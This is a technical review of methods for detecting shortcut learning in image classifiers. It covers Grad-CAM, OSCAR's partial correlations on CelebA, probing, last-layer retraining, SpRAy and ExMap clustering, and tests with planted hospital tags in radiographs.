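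In their comparison with group DRO, Park and colleagues also wrongly treat a map that covers only part of the bird as a sign of incomplete learning. A network that identifies a duck from its bill alone is not using a shortcut. A map confined to the bird is also weak evidence that the network ignores the background, because the background's influence moves in late layers. Some attribution methods may also favour whatever stands out visually, which in these images is usually the bird.

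Grad-CAM keeps only positive values, so it can also miss the background's influence in the minority groups. Suppose a network correctly labels a landbird on water, although the water lowered its score for "landbird". The map for "landbird" leaves out the water and may show a clean outline of the bird. The energy pointing game also ignores negative values and would give this map a high score. To see the water's influence, one would have to draw the map for "waterbird" too, or change the background and check whether the "landbird" score changes.

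Heat maps can still be useful alongside a measurement. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, use Grad-CAM maps as a qualitative check and add scores for how much of the map and how much of the network's output depends on the core feature. They test this on Dominoes, where each image joins a photograph of an object to a handwritten digit. The label depends on the photograph, and the digit is the shortcut. They replace the photograph with one from another example, measure how much the output changes, then do the same with the digit. The photograph's share of the total change is their Core Effect Percentage.

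An ordinary network trained with the shortcut scored 69.9%, retraining its last layer raised this to 81.6%, and the paper's method reached 95.2%. A control model trained on data in which the digits did not predict the label scored 95.6%. The control's score is a baseline for networks trained without the shortcut, and a gallery of heat maps has no such baseline.

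## CelebA: hair colour and gender in the same face

The tests on Waterbirds depend on a mask that separates the bird from the background. Nobody can draw such a mask for CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the shortcut is gender. The hair's colour determines the label, but its length and cut suggest whether the person is a man or a woman, as do the jaw, brows, skin and any beard or make-up. A heat map that highlights the hair could therefore come from a network that uses its colour or from one that uses its length.

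Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, replaced the mask with a comparison between networks. Their method, OSCAR, measures how far the hair-colour network being audited and a gender classifier agree on which parts of the image matter. Some of this agreement is uninformative, since almost any network for faces will rank the face above the corners of the picture. OSCAR therefore uses a control model, trained to classify hair colour on roughly balanced groups, which indicates how much agreement to expect without the shortcut.

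### From heat maps to one correlation

Achara and colleagues drew two training sets from CelebA:

| Group | Audited model | Control model |
|---|---|---|
| Women, not blond | 25 | 2,500 |
| Men, not blond | 4,975 | 2,500 |
| Women, blond | 4,975 | 2,500 |
| Men, blond | 25 | 1,374 |

In the audited model's training set, gender alone predicts the correct label 99.5% of the time. The correlation is far weaker in the full CelebA training set. The gender classifier is trained on the same images as the control, but with gender as the label, and reaches about 98% accuracy.

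The comparison then has four steps:

1. Compute a Grad-CAM map from each of the three networks for each of 1,000 test images, which contain equal numbers of men and women within each hair colour.
2. Cut each map into regions and average the attribution within each one. Squares of 16 by 16 pixels give 196 regions.
3. Rank the regions of each image, with 1 for the most important. Ranking discards scale, so an image with an unusually intense map counts no more than any other.
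4. Take the median rank of each region over all the test images. A region that ranks 2nd, 3rd and 40th in three images gets a 3. The result is one rank profile for each network.

The main statistic is a partial correlation between the profiles. Let *r* be the ordinary correlation between two profiles, with *A* for the audited model, *G* for the gender classifier and *C* for the control:

$$\rho_{AG\cdot C} = \frac{r_{AG} - r_{AC}\,r_{GC}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{AC}^2)(1 - r_{GC}^2)}}$$

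Correlating the residuals from two straight-line fits gives the same number. One fit predicts the audited model's ranks from the control's, and the other predicts the gender classifier's ranks from the control's. A high value means that the audited model and the gender classifier differ from the control in the same places.

Suppose there were only six regions, and X, Y and Z were three hair-colour networks to audit:

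| Region | Control | Gender classifier | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of hair | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Sides of hair | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Eyes | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Jaw | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Neck | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Background | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| *Correlation with gender classifier* | 0.43 | – | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| *Partial correlation, given the control* | – | – | 0.93 | 0.27 | −0.68 |

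The control and the gender classifier rank the first four regions in exactly opposite orders, but their correlation is still 0.43 because both put the neck and the background last. The partial correlation removes this uninformative agreement. For X, the numerator is 0.943 − 0.486 × 0.429 = 0.735 and the denominator is 0.790, which gives a partial correlation of 0.93, so X resembles the gender classifier well beyond what the control would explain.

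Achara and colleagues also split the partial correlation into a contribution from each region and map the contributions. Each contribution is the product of the region's two unexplained parts, after standardisation. For X, the jaw supplies 58% of the total. The background ranks last for both X and the gender classifier, but it still supplies 14% because both ranks are even lower than the fitted lines predict. A bright region on the map may therefore be one that both networks use little.

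### Adding images to the minority groups

On CelebA, the partial correlation was about 0.96 for a ResNet50 and 0.85 for an InceptionV3, another standard image network. It hardly changed with smaller squares, or with regions that followed the edges in the images. Worst-group accuracy was 20.8% for the ResNet50 and 17.2% for the InceptionV3, while a rule based on gender alone would score 0%. Both the heat maps and the group accuracies therefore indicate that the two networks relied heavily on gender. However, the InceptionV3's lower correlation suggests that it relied on gender less than the ResNet50 did, while its lower worst-group accuracy suggests that it relied on gender more. The correlation is thus a poor guide to the degree of reliance when the architectures differ.

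A better test varies the shortcut while keeping the architecture the same. Achara and colleagues raised the number of training images in each minority group from 25 to 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000, until the minority groups made up 40% of the training set. Only 1,374 images of blond men were available, so the sets of 1,500 and 2,000 must have included fewer of them or repeated some. Worst-group accuracy rose and the partial correlation fell. The maps of regional contributions highlighted the lower part of the face at first, then moved towards the hair.

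This is good evidence that Grad-CAM responds to what the networks rely on. If the maps only followed whatever stands out in a photograph of a face, the rankings would have changed little from step to step. Without the control, the correlation with the gender classifier was less sensitive to the changes in the training data. *Hide and Seek* (2026) applies the same idea to an attribution method that scores concepts instead of regions. It tested the method with an artificial shortcut in CelebA at 11 different rates. The scores for real concepts fell as the network relied more on the shortcut, and the correlation between these scores and the resulting gap in accuracy was 0.85.

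On CelebA, the partial correlation fell from positive to negative. Achara and colleagues take this to mean that a network trained on enough counterexamples avoids using the regions that indicate gender. They say the sign change also suggests a shortcut confined to particular parts of the image.

In the toy example, Y and Z each differ from the control by one swap of neighbouring ranks, yet their partial correlations are 0.27 and −0.68. When an audited model is almost the same as the control, the control explains nearly all of its profile and the correlation depends on the small remainder, which is a reason for caution. The last networks in the series came close to this situation because their training data were nearly as balanced as the control's. Achara and colleagues trained 100 versions of each model to check stability but only one for each of the other experiments, so the change of sign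 could partly reflect chance differences between training runs. A correlation of zero also doesn't show that a model doesn't rely on gender, since the correlation was already negative at the last step, when gender still gave the right label for 60% of the training images.

Achara and colleagues repeated the experiment on chest X-rays, with the same group sizes for the audited model. The task was to detect fluid around the lungs, and the shortcut was the patient's sex. The partial correlation was about 0.91 for the ResNet50 and 0.79 for the InceptionV3. Both values fell towards zero as minority images were added, without becoming strongly negative. They suggest that the signs of sex in an X-ray are diffuse, perhaps because breast tissue casts a wide shadow, but they warn that this explanation may not describe what the networks do.

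For brain MRI, the task was to detect Alzheimer's disease, and the regions came from a 95-part anatomical atlas. The partial correlation was 0.89. The minority groups had only 21 scans of four healthy men and 8 scans of two women with the disease, and the sex classifier was only 79% accurate. A method without masks would be most useful for these medical images, since clinicians generally can't point to the features that reveal a patient's sex in a brain scan.

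All of these results compare rankings, so they cannot establish that a region affects the output. To test this, Achara and colleagues changed the last grid of features before the network's final layer, reducing the weight of positions associated with the gender classifier and increasing the weight of positions associated with the control. They left the network's parameters unchanged. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose from 20.8% to 74.8% for the ResNet50 and from 17.2% to 38.0% for the InceptionV3. Weight maps with the same values in the wrong places gave average worst-group accuracies of 21.1% and 27.1%, respectively.

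The ResNet50 result is strong evidence that the method found places that mattered. Group labels did help the procedure, because Achara and colleagues used them to set the strength of the weighting on three quarters of the test images before measuring accuracy on the remaining quarter. On chest X-rays the same procedure had little effect, raising worst-group accuracy from 25.9% to 30.3% for one network and lowering it from 34.6% to 33.4% for the other.

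### What a network encodes and what it uses

A more common way to look for gender in a hair-colour network is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts gender from the network's internal values. Achara and colleagues trained one on the values just before the final layer. They report its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen man higher than a randomly chosen woman. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

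The probe detected gender with an AUC of 0.982 in the ResNet50 with 25 images in each minority group and 0.972 in the balanced control. For the InceptionV3, the AUCs were 0.944 and 0.942. Although the balanced controls had much higher worst-group accuracy, an auditor using only the probe would have concluded that they were as biased as the other networks.

The probe measures what a network encodes, but an encoded feature may not affect the prediction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that internal values may include leftovers from earlier processing that later layers never use. Networks for CelebA are usually pretrained on a large general image collection, and training them on hair colour does not specifically push them to discard what they already encode about men and women.

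Grad-CAM can show a difference between two networks that a probe does not detect. In a ResNet, the final layer averages each grid of features over the image and multiplies the average by a weight. The gradient that Grad-CAM uses for each grid is proportional to that weight. Two networks with identical features but different final weights would therefore give identical probe results and different heat maps.

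Medical imaging clearly shows the same gap. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) trained many networks to detect fluid around the lungs while strengthening or weakening their encoding of the patient's age. They compared networks from which a probe could estimate age equally well, with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of life when the training data were balanced by age, and by 47% when the data linked age to the disease.

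A model can also use information in layers where a probe decodes it poorly. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count shapes and copied internal values from one image's run into another's. In the middle layers, copying the values at a single shape's position could change the model's count, even though a probe decoded the count poorly from such positions. In the final layers, the probe was more than 90% accurate at those positions, but copying the values had no effect.

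*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes earlier work on language that erased the information a probe had found and measured the effect on behaviour. How well the probe worked did not reliably indicate how much the information mattered. Achara and colleagues removed the single direction in the internal values that their probe used for gender, and the predictions of both the biased and the balanced networks barely changed. Yet the biased network's worst-group accuracy shows that gender did matter to its predictions. The information was probably available in other directions as well, so a null result from this kind of erasure does not show that a network ignores gender.

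### Retraining the last layer

A network can also encode the core feature without using it well. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, retrained the last layer of ERM networks on held-out images balanced by group. With CelebA's usual training set, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%, close to the 88.9% of group DRO, while average accuracy fell from 95.3% to 91.3%. The ERM network must have encoded hair colour well enough to classify most blond men correctly, but its original last layer used that information poorly.

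*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) also tested group DRO networks with a new last layer. When ERM networks had a new last layer too, group DRO and similar methods were at most one or two percentage points better than ERM on any of the datasets. Most of group DRO's advantage therefore came from how it weighted features in the last layer.

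Izmailov and colleagues also found that networks do not always learn the core feature from hair-colour training. A large network that had never trained on CelebA reached 88.3% accuracy on the worst group with only a new last layer, compared with 92.2% for the best network that had trained on it. For many networks, gender became harder to decode during hair-colour training. The probe score for gender can therefore fall while the network still makes many errors on blond men.

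The recovery depends on the held-out data, because a new last layer learns to use gender again if gender still predicts hair colour in that data. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) controlled how common the minority groups were at each stage and kept the amount of data constant. Retraining brought significant gains over ERM only when the held-out set was better balanced than the original training set.

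Shortcuts also cause errors through layers before the last one. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, trained pairs of networks that shared some layers, one on clean data and one on data with a shortcut, to see which layers caused the extra errors. No single block of layers was responsible on CelebA or the other datasets. Early layers contributed mostly by encoding the shortcut, and later layers by losing core features. Their CelebA data tied gender to hair colour in at least 15 of every 16 training images, a much stronger correlation than usual, which may explain why more of the core feature was lost. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, likewise conclude that networks remain susceptible to shortcuts after last-layer retraining, even when worst-group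 accuracy improves.

### Labels, alignment and neighbouring regions

OSCAR needs no mask, but it needs a gender label for each training image, both to build the control and to train the gender classifier. Anyone with such labels for the test images can compute worst-group accuracy directly, which takes less work and is better evidence that a shortcut exists. OSCAR's main contribution is to indicate where in the image the shortcut lies, though it cannot discover a shortcut that nobody has thought of.

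The control is only approximately free of the shortcut. Because there were too few blond men, 50% of the women and 35% of the men in its training set were blond, so gender still weakly predicted hair colour. If the control used gender slightly, the partial correlation would remove some of the agreement it is supposed to measure. The gender classifier was trained on the same images, so it could also have used hair colour as a weak cue. Achara and colleagues therefore describe the control as an approximate reference. With correlations around 0.9, the imbalance is unlikely to have changed the main finding.

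Taking a median rank for each square also requires the images to line up. CelebA faces occupy roughly the same position after cropping, so a given square contains the same feature, such as hair or jaw, in nearly every image. In Waterbirds the bird can be anywhere, so the median for a square would mix birds with scenery.

Achara and colleagues tested significance by shuffling the regions 10,000 times and counting how often the shuffled regions produced a correlation as large as the real one. Shuffling treats the regions as independent, but neighbouring parts of a heat map have similar values, so two unrelated smooth maps can correlate strongly by chance. The problem is acute with Grad-CAM because, for images of this size, the last block of a ResNet50 yields a grid of only 7 by 7 values, which the method enlarges to cover the whole picture.

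Randomly shuffling *n* regions gives correlations with a standard deviation of about 1/√(*n* − 1). With 196 squares, anything beyond roughly ±0.14 counts as significant at the usual 5% level. Halving the width of the squares gives 784 of them and lowers the threshold to ±0.07, although the map contains no new information. If the 49 original values were independent, the threshold would be about ±0.28, but they are not, so the right threshold is higher still. A correlation of 0.96 is still clearly significant, but the test is unreliable for the small correlations that appear once a network has nearly stopped using the shortcut. Achara and colleagues also resampled the test images to obtain confidence intervals, which account for the choice of images but not for the dependence between regions. A fairer test could shift one whole map relative to the other, which would preserve its smoothness.

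A profile pooled over 1,000 images also describes only the typical case. If a network uses a shortcut in a few per cent of the images, the median rank of each region will hardly change. Finding those images requires a method that does not pool the heat maps, such as clustering.

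## Finding minority groups by clustering heat maps

If heat maps show what a network relies on, the images it classifies by the shortcut should have different maps from the images it classifies by the core feature. Clustering the maps by similarity should then roughly recover the groups without group labels. This would be useful because group DRO and last-layer retraining both need those labels. Clustering also tests the maps, since researchers can compare the clusters with a benchmark's true groups.

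The test is easiest when only some images contain the shortcut. If a network relies on a watermark, its maps should highlight the watermark in images that have one and the object in the rest. In Waterbirds, however, every image has a background. If a network uses only the background and each map explains the predicted class, the maps will highlight the background for landbirds on both land and water. If the maps all explain the same class, they will differ, because land counts towards "landbird" and water counts against it.

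### Spectral Relevance Analysis

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, proposed Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.) The method takes the images of one class and has five steps:

1. Compute a map for each image with layer-wise relevance propagation.
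2. Shrink the maps to the same small grid by adding up the relevance in each cell. Lapuschkin and colleagues used 20 by 20 cells and got similar results with grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50.
3. Build a graph in which each map is a point, and link it to the *k* maps most similar to it, where *k* is the logarithm of the number of maps.
4. Use the graph to estimate how many clusters there are, and assign each map to one of them.
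5. Look at the maps and images in each cluster, and work out what the network relied on.

The fourth step is spectral clustering. Let *W* be a table with a 1 for each pair of linked maps and a 0 for every other pair, and let *D* be a diagonal table with each map's number of links. The graph Laplacian is

$$L = D - W$$

and the number of its eigenvalues equal to zero is the number of separate pieces in the graph. Suppose there are five maps, three of them all linked to one another and the other two linked as a pair. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2, 3 and 3, with two zeros for the two pieces. Real clusters usually have a few links between them. If a weak link of weight 0.1 joins the two pieces, the second eigenvalue rises to about 0.08 and the third stays near 2. The jump between them, called the eigengap, still indicates two clusters. (Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised version of *L*,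 which lets them compare classes of different sizes.)

SpRAy was first applied to photographs of horses, some of which had a watermark that an older type of classifier had learned to use. The classifier's heat maps formed four clusters: one for horses and riders, one for hurdles and other riding equipment, and two for the watermark. One watermark cluster held portrait photographs and the other landscape ones, probably because the watermark falls in different cells of the grid. The number of clusters therefore need not match the number of shortcuts.

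Two comparisons suggest that these clusters came from the classifier and not just from the photographs. Clustering the photographs gave a single dense cluster, and so did clustering the heat maps of a neural network whose predictions hardly depended on the watermark.

SpRAy also found a shortcut that the researchers had missed when they inspected maps by hand. In one cluster of aeroplane photographs, the neural network's maps highlighted the top and bottom edges. The researchers had padded the images to make them square by repeating the border pixels, which for aeroplanes often meant plain blue sky. When they padded the images in other ways, the average "aeroplane" score fell every time, and random noise lowered it most. This is much stronger evidence that the network relied on the padding than the cluster alone, because changing the padding tested the network directly.

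*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) adapted SpRAy to larger datasets. The adapted method uses the eigenvectors of the graph as coordinates for the heat maps, then plots the maps in two dimensions with t-SNE or UMAP, which are designed to keep similar points close together. A person can then pick out the clusters by eye.

### ExMap

In *ExMap*, Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer (2024) used the clusters to train a robust network. They first trained an ordinary network, computed relevance maps for the validation images and clustered all the maps together. They treated each combination of cluster and class label as a pseudo-group, then retrained the last layer on data balanced across the pseudo-groups.

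An earlier method, GEORGE, clusters the network's internal features from just before the final layer. Chakraborty and colleagues argue that heat maps should work better because they leave out features that the network encodes but does not use. They tested both methods on Waterbirds, CelebA, coloured handwritten digits and UrbanCars. In UrbanCars, the task is to tell city cars from country cars, and the shortcut is either the background or an object next to the car. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, and the last three columns all use last-layer retraining:

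| Dataset | ERM | Clustered features | Clustered heat maps | True groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 76.8 | 91.7 | 92.5 | 92.1 |
| CelebA | 41.1 | 83.3 | 84.4 | 86.9 |
| Coloured digits | 39.6 | 71.7 | 72.5 | 74.2 |
| UrbanCars, background | 55.6 | 69.1 | 71.4 | 77.5 |
| UrbanCars, object | 50.8 | 76.9 | 79.2 | 84.7 |

Clustering heat maps worked better than clustering internal features on every dataset, by 0.8 to 2.3 points. The choice of training method mattered far more. Group DRO with GEORGE's clusters reached only 76.2% on Waterbirds and 53.7% on CelebA.

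The Waterbirds result is weak evidence that the clusters match the groups. The Waterbirds validation images already split each kind of bird evenly between land and water, so random pseudo-groups within each class would also give a nearly balanced set for retraining. This may be why k-means, a simpler clustering algorithm, did as well as spectral clustering on this dataset. CelebA is a better test because blond men are rare in its validation images as well as its training images, though balancing the two hair colours probably accounts for some of the gain.

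Clustering heat maps had the clearest advantage when UrbanCars contained both shortcuts at once. On images where the background and the object were both unusual for the car, accuracy was 69.0 points below average for the ERM network, 63.4 points with clustered features and 30.7 points with clustered heat maps. With true labels for both shortcuts, the gap was 14.2 points. True labels for the background alone left a gap of 33.2 points and doubled the gap on images where only the object was unusual.

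### Small datasets with very rare groups

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested SpRAy on small datasets with very few minority-group images, as is common in medicine. Four of their five datasets had 800 training and 200 validation images, with only 8 training and 2 validation images in each minority group. In the symmetric version of each dataset, the shortcut matched the label in 98% of the images of both classes. In the asymmetric version, it did so in only one class and the other class was evenly split, which left a single minority group. They kept the original proportions of the fifth dataset, Follicles, which has 1,507 images.

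Squares is an artificial dataset in which the task is to tell whether a small square is dark or bright. In CelebA Smiling, every photograph has an added watermark, which is more opaque in most pictures of smiling people. Camelyon17 contains tissue images from two hospitals, and the images differ in colour because the hospitals' equipment differs. Follicles contains microscope images of ovarian follicles, which the network should classify by their layers of cells, not their size.

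Delzer and Bender report the size of each group that SpRAy produced and the percentage of its images that belonged there. These figures imply the following counts for the training and validation images combined:

| Dataset | Shortcut | Version | Minority images found | Other images included by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | background brightness | symmetric | 19 of 20 | 2 |
| Squares | background brightness | asymmetric | 9 of 10 | 0 |
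| CelebA Smiling | watermark opacity | symmetric | 13 of 20 | 29 |
| CelebA Smiling | watermark opacity | asymmetric | no usable clusters | – |
| CelebA Blond | gender | both | no usable clusters | – |
| Camelyon17 | colour cast | symmetric | 8 of 10 in one class, no usable clusters in the other | 3 |
| Camelyon17 | colour cast | asymmetric | 9 of 10 | 2 |
| Follicles | follicle size | original | 162 of 239 | 75 |

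Recovery was nearly perfect on Squares and much worse on most of the other datasets. The good result on asymmetric Camelyon17 covers only one class. In the evenly split class, SpRAy assigned about two thirds of the images to the right hospital, compared with the half that guessing would get right.

Automatic clustering almost never produced usable labels, so Delzer and Bender plotted the maps and drew the clusters by hand. They also tried many settings, including which network layer to take the attributions from. They doubt that someone who did not know the shortcut could have obtained the same results.

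On symmetric Camelyon17, a few images had a black bar across them, and SpRAy grouped images by the bar instead of the colour cast. On CelebA Blond, it grouped them by background colour. Both features may have been extra shortcuts that arose by chance in such small samples. If the network did use the background colour, those clusters were faithful to the network, even though they count as failures against the gender groups. Delzer and Bender had no background labels to check this.

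They suggest other reasons for the failures. Gender shows in many features of a face, and eight images may be too few to form a recognisable pattern. The watermark in CelebA Smiling varied continuously in opacity, so there was no sharp boundary for the clusters to follow. Maps that were easy for a person to read did not reliably give better clusters, and on Squares, maps of poor visual quality often worked very well.

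### Correcting the networks

Delzer and Bender compared five ways of correcting a network that had learned the shortcut. Two were group DRO and last-layer retraining. Three came from research on explanations:

- P-ClArC estimates a direction in the network's internal values that corresponds to the shortcut, and removes it.
- RR-ClArC estimates the same kind of direction and trains the network further with a penalty for being sensitive to it.
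- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) alters images until the network changes its answer. A teacher checks whether the true class has changed as well. If not, the altered image joins the training data with its original label.

Every method except CFKD needs group labels, so Delzer and Bender ran the other four once with true labels and once with SpRAy's. They chose between settings mainly by average group accuracy, the mean of the four group accuracies. With true labels, the averages over all nine dataset versions were as follows, in per cent:

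| Method | Average group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 64.7 | 22.3 |
| Last-layer retraining | 68.8 | 35.8 |
| Group DRO | 71.3 | 48.4 |
| P-ClArC | 75.2 | 47.9 |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9 | 60.5 |
| CFKD | 84.1 | 63.4 |

The explanation-based methods did better overall, although P-ClArC was no better than group DRO on the worst group. On asymmetric Camelyon17, last-layer retraining performed best, and CFKD did not improve average group accuracy.

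The conditions favoured some methods over others. On every dataset but Follicles, last-layer retraining had only 32 images, all from the original training set. The network usually classified these correctly already, so retraining could learn little from them. Only CFKD had a teacher, a network trained on balanced data that stood in for a human expert. The results are also weak evidence about heat maps, because the two ClArC methods, when given true labels, compute their direction from those labels and do not use heat maps.

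SpRAy's labels were good enough to use on five dataset versions. The table shows average group accuracy with true labels, followed by the result with SpRAy's labels:

| Dataset | Uncorrected | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 52.1 → 52.1 | 61.3 → 64.2 | 78.6 → 76.1 | 79.6 → 86.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 73.9 → 68.8 | 77.1 → 76.8 | 85.2 → 76.2 | 92.4 → 90.4 |
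| CelebA Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 57.5 → 54.0 | 56.3 → 59.6 | 65.9 → 64.6 | 68.7 → 57.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.8 → 77.5 | 81.0 → 77.0 | 81.5 → 76.5 | 75.1 → 75.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 82.7 → 76.1 | 79.2 → 73.5 | 76.6 → 78.3 | 79.8 → 68.8 |

The average loss is 2.8 points, but label errors are not the only cause of the differences. SpRAy's labels for Squares were almost identical to the true ones, yet P-ClArC lost 9.0 points on the asymmetric version and RR-ClArC gained 7.2 on the symmetric one.

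### Choosing a model with two validation images

Much of this variation probably arises because Delzer and Bender had to choose between trained models using only two validation images per minority group. The measured accuracy of a minority group can then only be 0, 50 or 100%, and a single image changes the average group accuracy by 12.5 points. A model that classifies 30% of a minority group correctly has a 9% chance of getting both images right and so appearing perfect on that group. A search through many settings is likely to find some models that score perfectly by chance.

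The problem occurred even with true labels. On asymmetric CelebA Blond, removing the shortcut with P-ClArC gave the highest validation accuracy at layer 1 but the highest test accuracy at layer 6. On Follicles, the chosen P-ClArC model scored 76.6%, but estimating the direction differently would have given 81.1%.

Wrong labels made it harder to choose the best model. RR-ClArC scored only 57.0% on CelebA Smiling with SpRAy's labels, but one of the 20 models with the highest validation scores did about as well on the test data as the best model trained with true labels. The training labels were therefore good enough for a successful correction, but mislabelled validation images led to the wrong choice of model. Group DRO and last-layer retraining have fewer settings to tune, so there are fewer chances for this kind of error.

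### What recovered groups prove

Clustering can also recover groups without heat maps. *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) clusters the images of each class using features from CLIP, without training CLIP on the task, and uses the clusters to generate extra training images. It reports a purity of 93.7% on Waterbirds and 98.2% on CelebA, where purity measures how consistently the images in a cluster share the same shortcut value. The Waterbirds figure means little, because a single cluster of all the landbirds would be 95% pure. The CelebA figure is more informative because people without blond hair are split almost evenly between women and men, although purity tends to rise with the number of clusters. If image content alone can separate men from women, heat maps might also separate them simply because they retain traces of the image.

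High accuracy after retraining doesn't prove that the groups were right either. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, blurred each Waterbirds training image and flagged it if the network's prediction changed. This flagged 169 of the 240 minority images, but also 293 majority images. Retraining on the resulting pseudo-groups still raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% for the true groups. The experiment covers one dataset and a single run. Rough groups can be enough because giving flagged and unflagged images equal weight within each class raises the minority share from 5% to about 18% for landbirds and 26% for waterbirds.

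Clusters can also follow the position of an object. SpRAy compares maps cell by cell, so two maps that correctly highlight birds on opposite sides of the picture can differ as much as a map that highlights a bird and one that highlights its background. As with OSCAR's median ranks, this is a bigger problem for Waterbirds than for CelebA, where the faces are aligned.

The comparisons Lapuschkin and colleagues made with the horse photographs help rule out these alternatives. Clusters that also appear among the images themselves, or among a control model's heat maps, are poor evidence of what the network relies on. Neither Chakraborty and colleagues nor Delzer and Bender report both comparisons, so the groups they recovered are weaker evidence about heat maps than SpRAy's original watermark clusters.

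## Radiographs with a planted hospital tag

When Delzer and Bender's clusters followed background colour instead of gender, nobody could tell whether the method had failed or had found a second shortcut. Planting a shortcut removes much of this uncertainty. The experimenters add a feature to one class of training images, then add it to other images after training to see whether the network's predictions change. They therefore know how strongly the network relies on the feature before they look at any explanation.

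In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used this approach to test explanations in a situation that earlier experiments had mostly avoided. They imagined an engineer who receives a network for detecting knee arthritis and does not know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the radiograph. They asked whether explanations would reveal the problem.

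Their spurious score measures reliance on the shortcut. For a network *f* and a shortcut planted in class *j*, it is

$$\mathrm{SC}_j(f) = P\big(f(x^{+}) = j \,\big|\, f(x) \neq j\big)$$

where *x* is an image without the shortcut and *x⁺* is the same image with the shortcut added. Suppose a network assigns 40 of 200 untagged radiographs to the class that had the tag in training. If adding the tag moves 144 of the other 160 into that class, the score is 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues counted a network as using the shortcut if it scored above 0.85. They called it normal if it scored below 0.1 for every class and every shortcut in the study.

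The score compares two versions of the same image, so it isolates the effect of the tag better than a comparison between groups of different images. But the thresholds exclude networks with intermediate scores, which are probably the most common in practice. A network with a high score may also still use the bones, since it needs other evidence to classify untagged images.

### Three shortcuts and three kinds of explanation

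The experiments covered three tasks: sorting radiographs of children's hands into five stages of bone development (12,282 training images), grading arthritis in knee radiographs on a five-level scale (5,778 training images), and recognising ten breeds of dog. For each task, Adebayo and colleagues planted a text tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background in one class. In the hand radiographs, the tag read "MGH" and marked the pre-puberty class. The researchers trained five networks for each condition.

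They tested four attribution methods: gradient maps, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop. Guided Backprop is a gradient map that discards negative values at each step back through the network, which tends to give cleaner pictures.

The concept activation method, TCAV, tests how a network responds to a whole concept, such as a hospital tag, instead of single pixels. The user collects images that show the concept and trains a linear classifier to separate the network's internal values for these images from its values for other images. This gives a direction inside the network that represents the concept. TCAV then measures whether moving in that direction raises the score of a given class.

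Influence functions look for the training images behind a prediction. They estimate how much the loss on a test image *x_t* would change if a training image *x_i* had a little more weight in training:

$$I(x_t, x_i) = -\nabla_\theta \ell(x_t)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(x_i)$$

Here *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. If a network relies on the tag, the training images ranked highest for a tagged test image should also be tagged. The formula is inaccurate for deep networks, so Adebayo and colleagues applied it to linear models that imitated the networks.

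### Known and unknown shortcuts

The study has three measures, and each compares two sets of explanations:

- **Detection of a known shortcut.** How similar is the explanation of a tagged image, from a network that uses the tag, to a map that marks only the tag? A high value is good.
- **Cause for concern.** How similar are the explanations of untagged images from a network that uses the tag and from a normal one? A high value is bad, because nothing in the explanations would warn the user.
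- **False alarm.** How similar are the explanations of tagged images from a normal network and from one that uses the tag? A high value is bad here too. A second version compares the normal network's map with the map that marks only the tag.

These are the average similarities for the tag in the hand radiographs:

| Measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
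| Detection, shortcut known | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm, against a network that uses the tag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm, against the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that users who already suspect a network relies on a visible tag can use the maps to confirm it. They also conclude that the maps tend to mark the tag even when the network ignores it, perhaps because the tag stands out visually. *Feature salience* (2026) supports this explanation. The false alarms look worst for dog breeds, where gradient maps from normal networks were more similar to the tag alone (0.76) than were maps from networks that used the tag (0.71).

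For the blurred background, detection fell to between 0.13 and 0.21 on the hand radiographs, even when the shortcut was known. This result is less certain because an appendix lists values from 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison and does not explain the difference.

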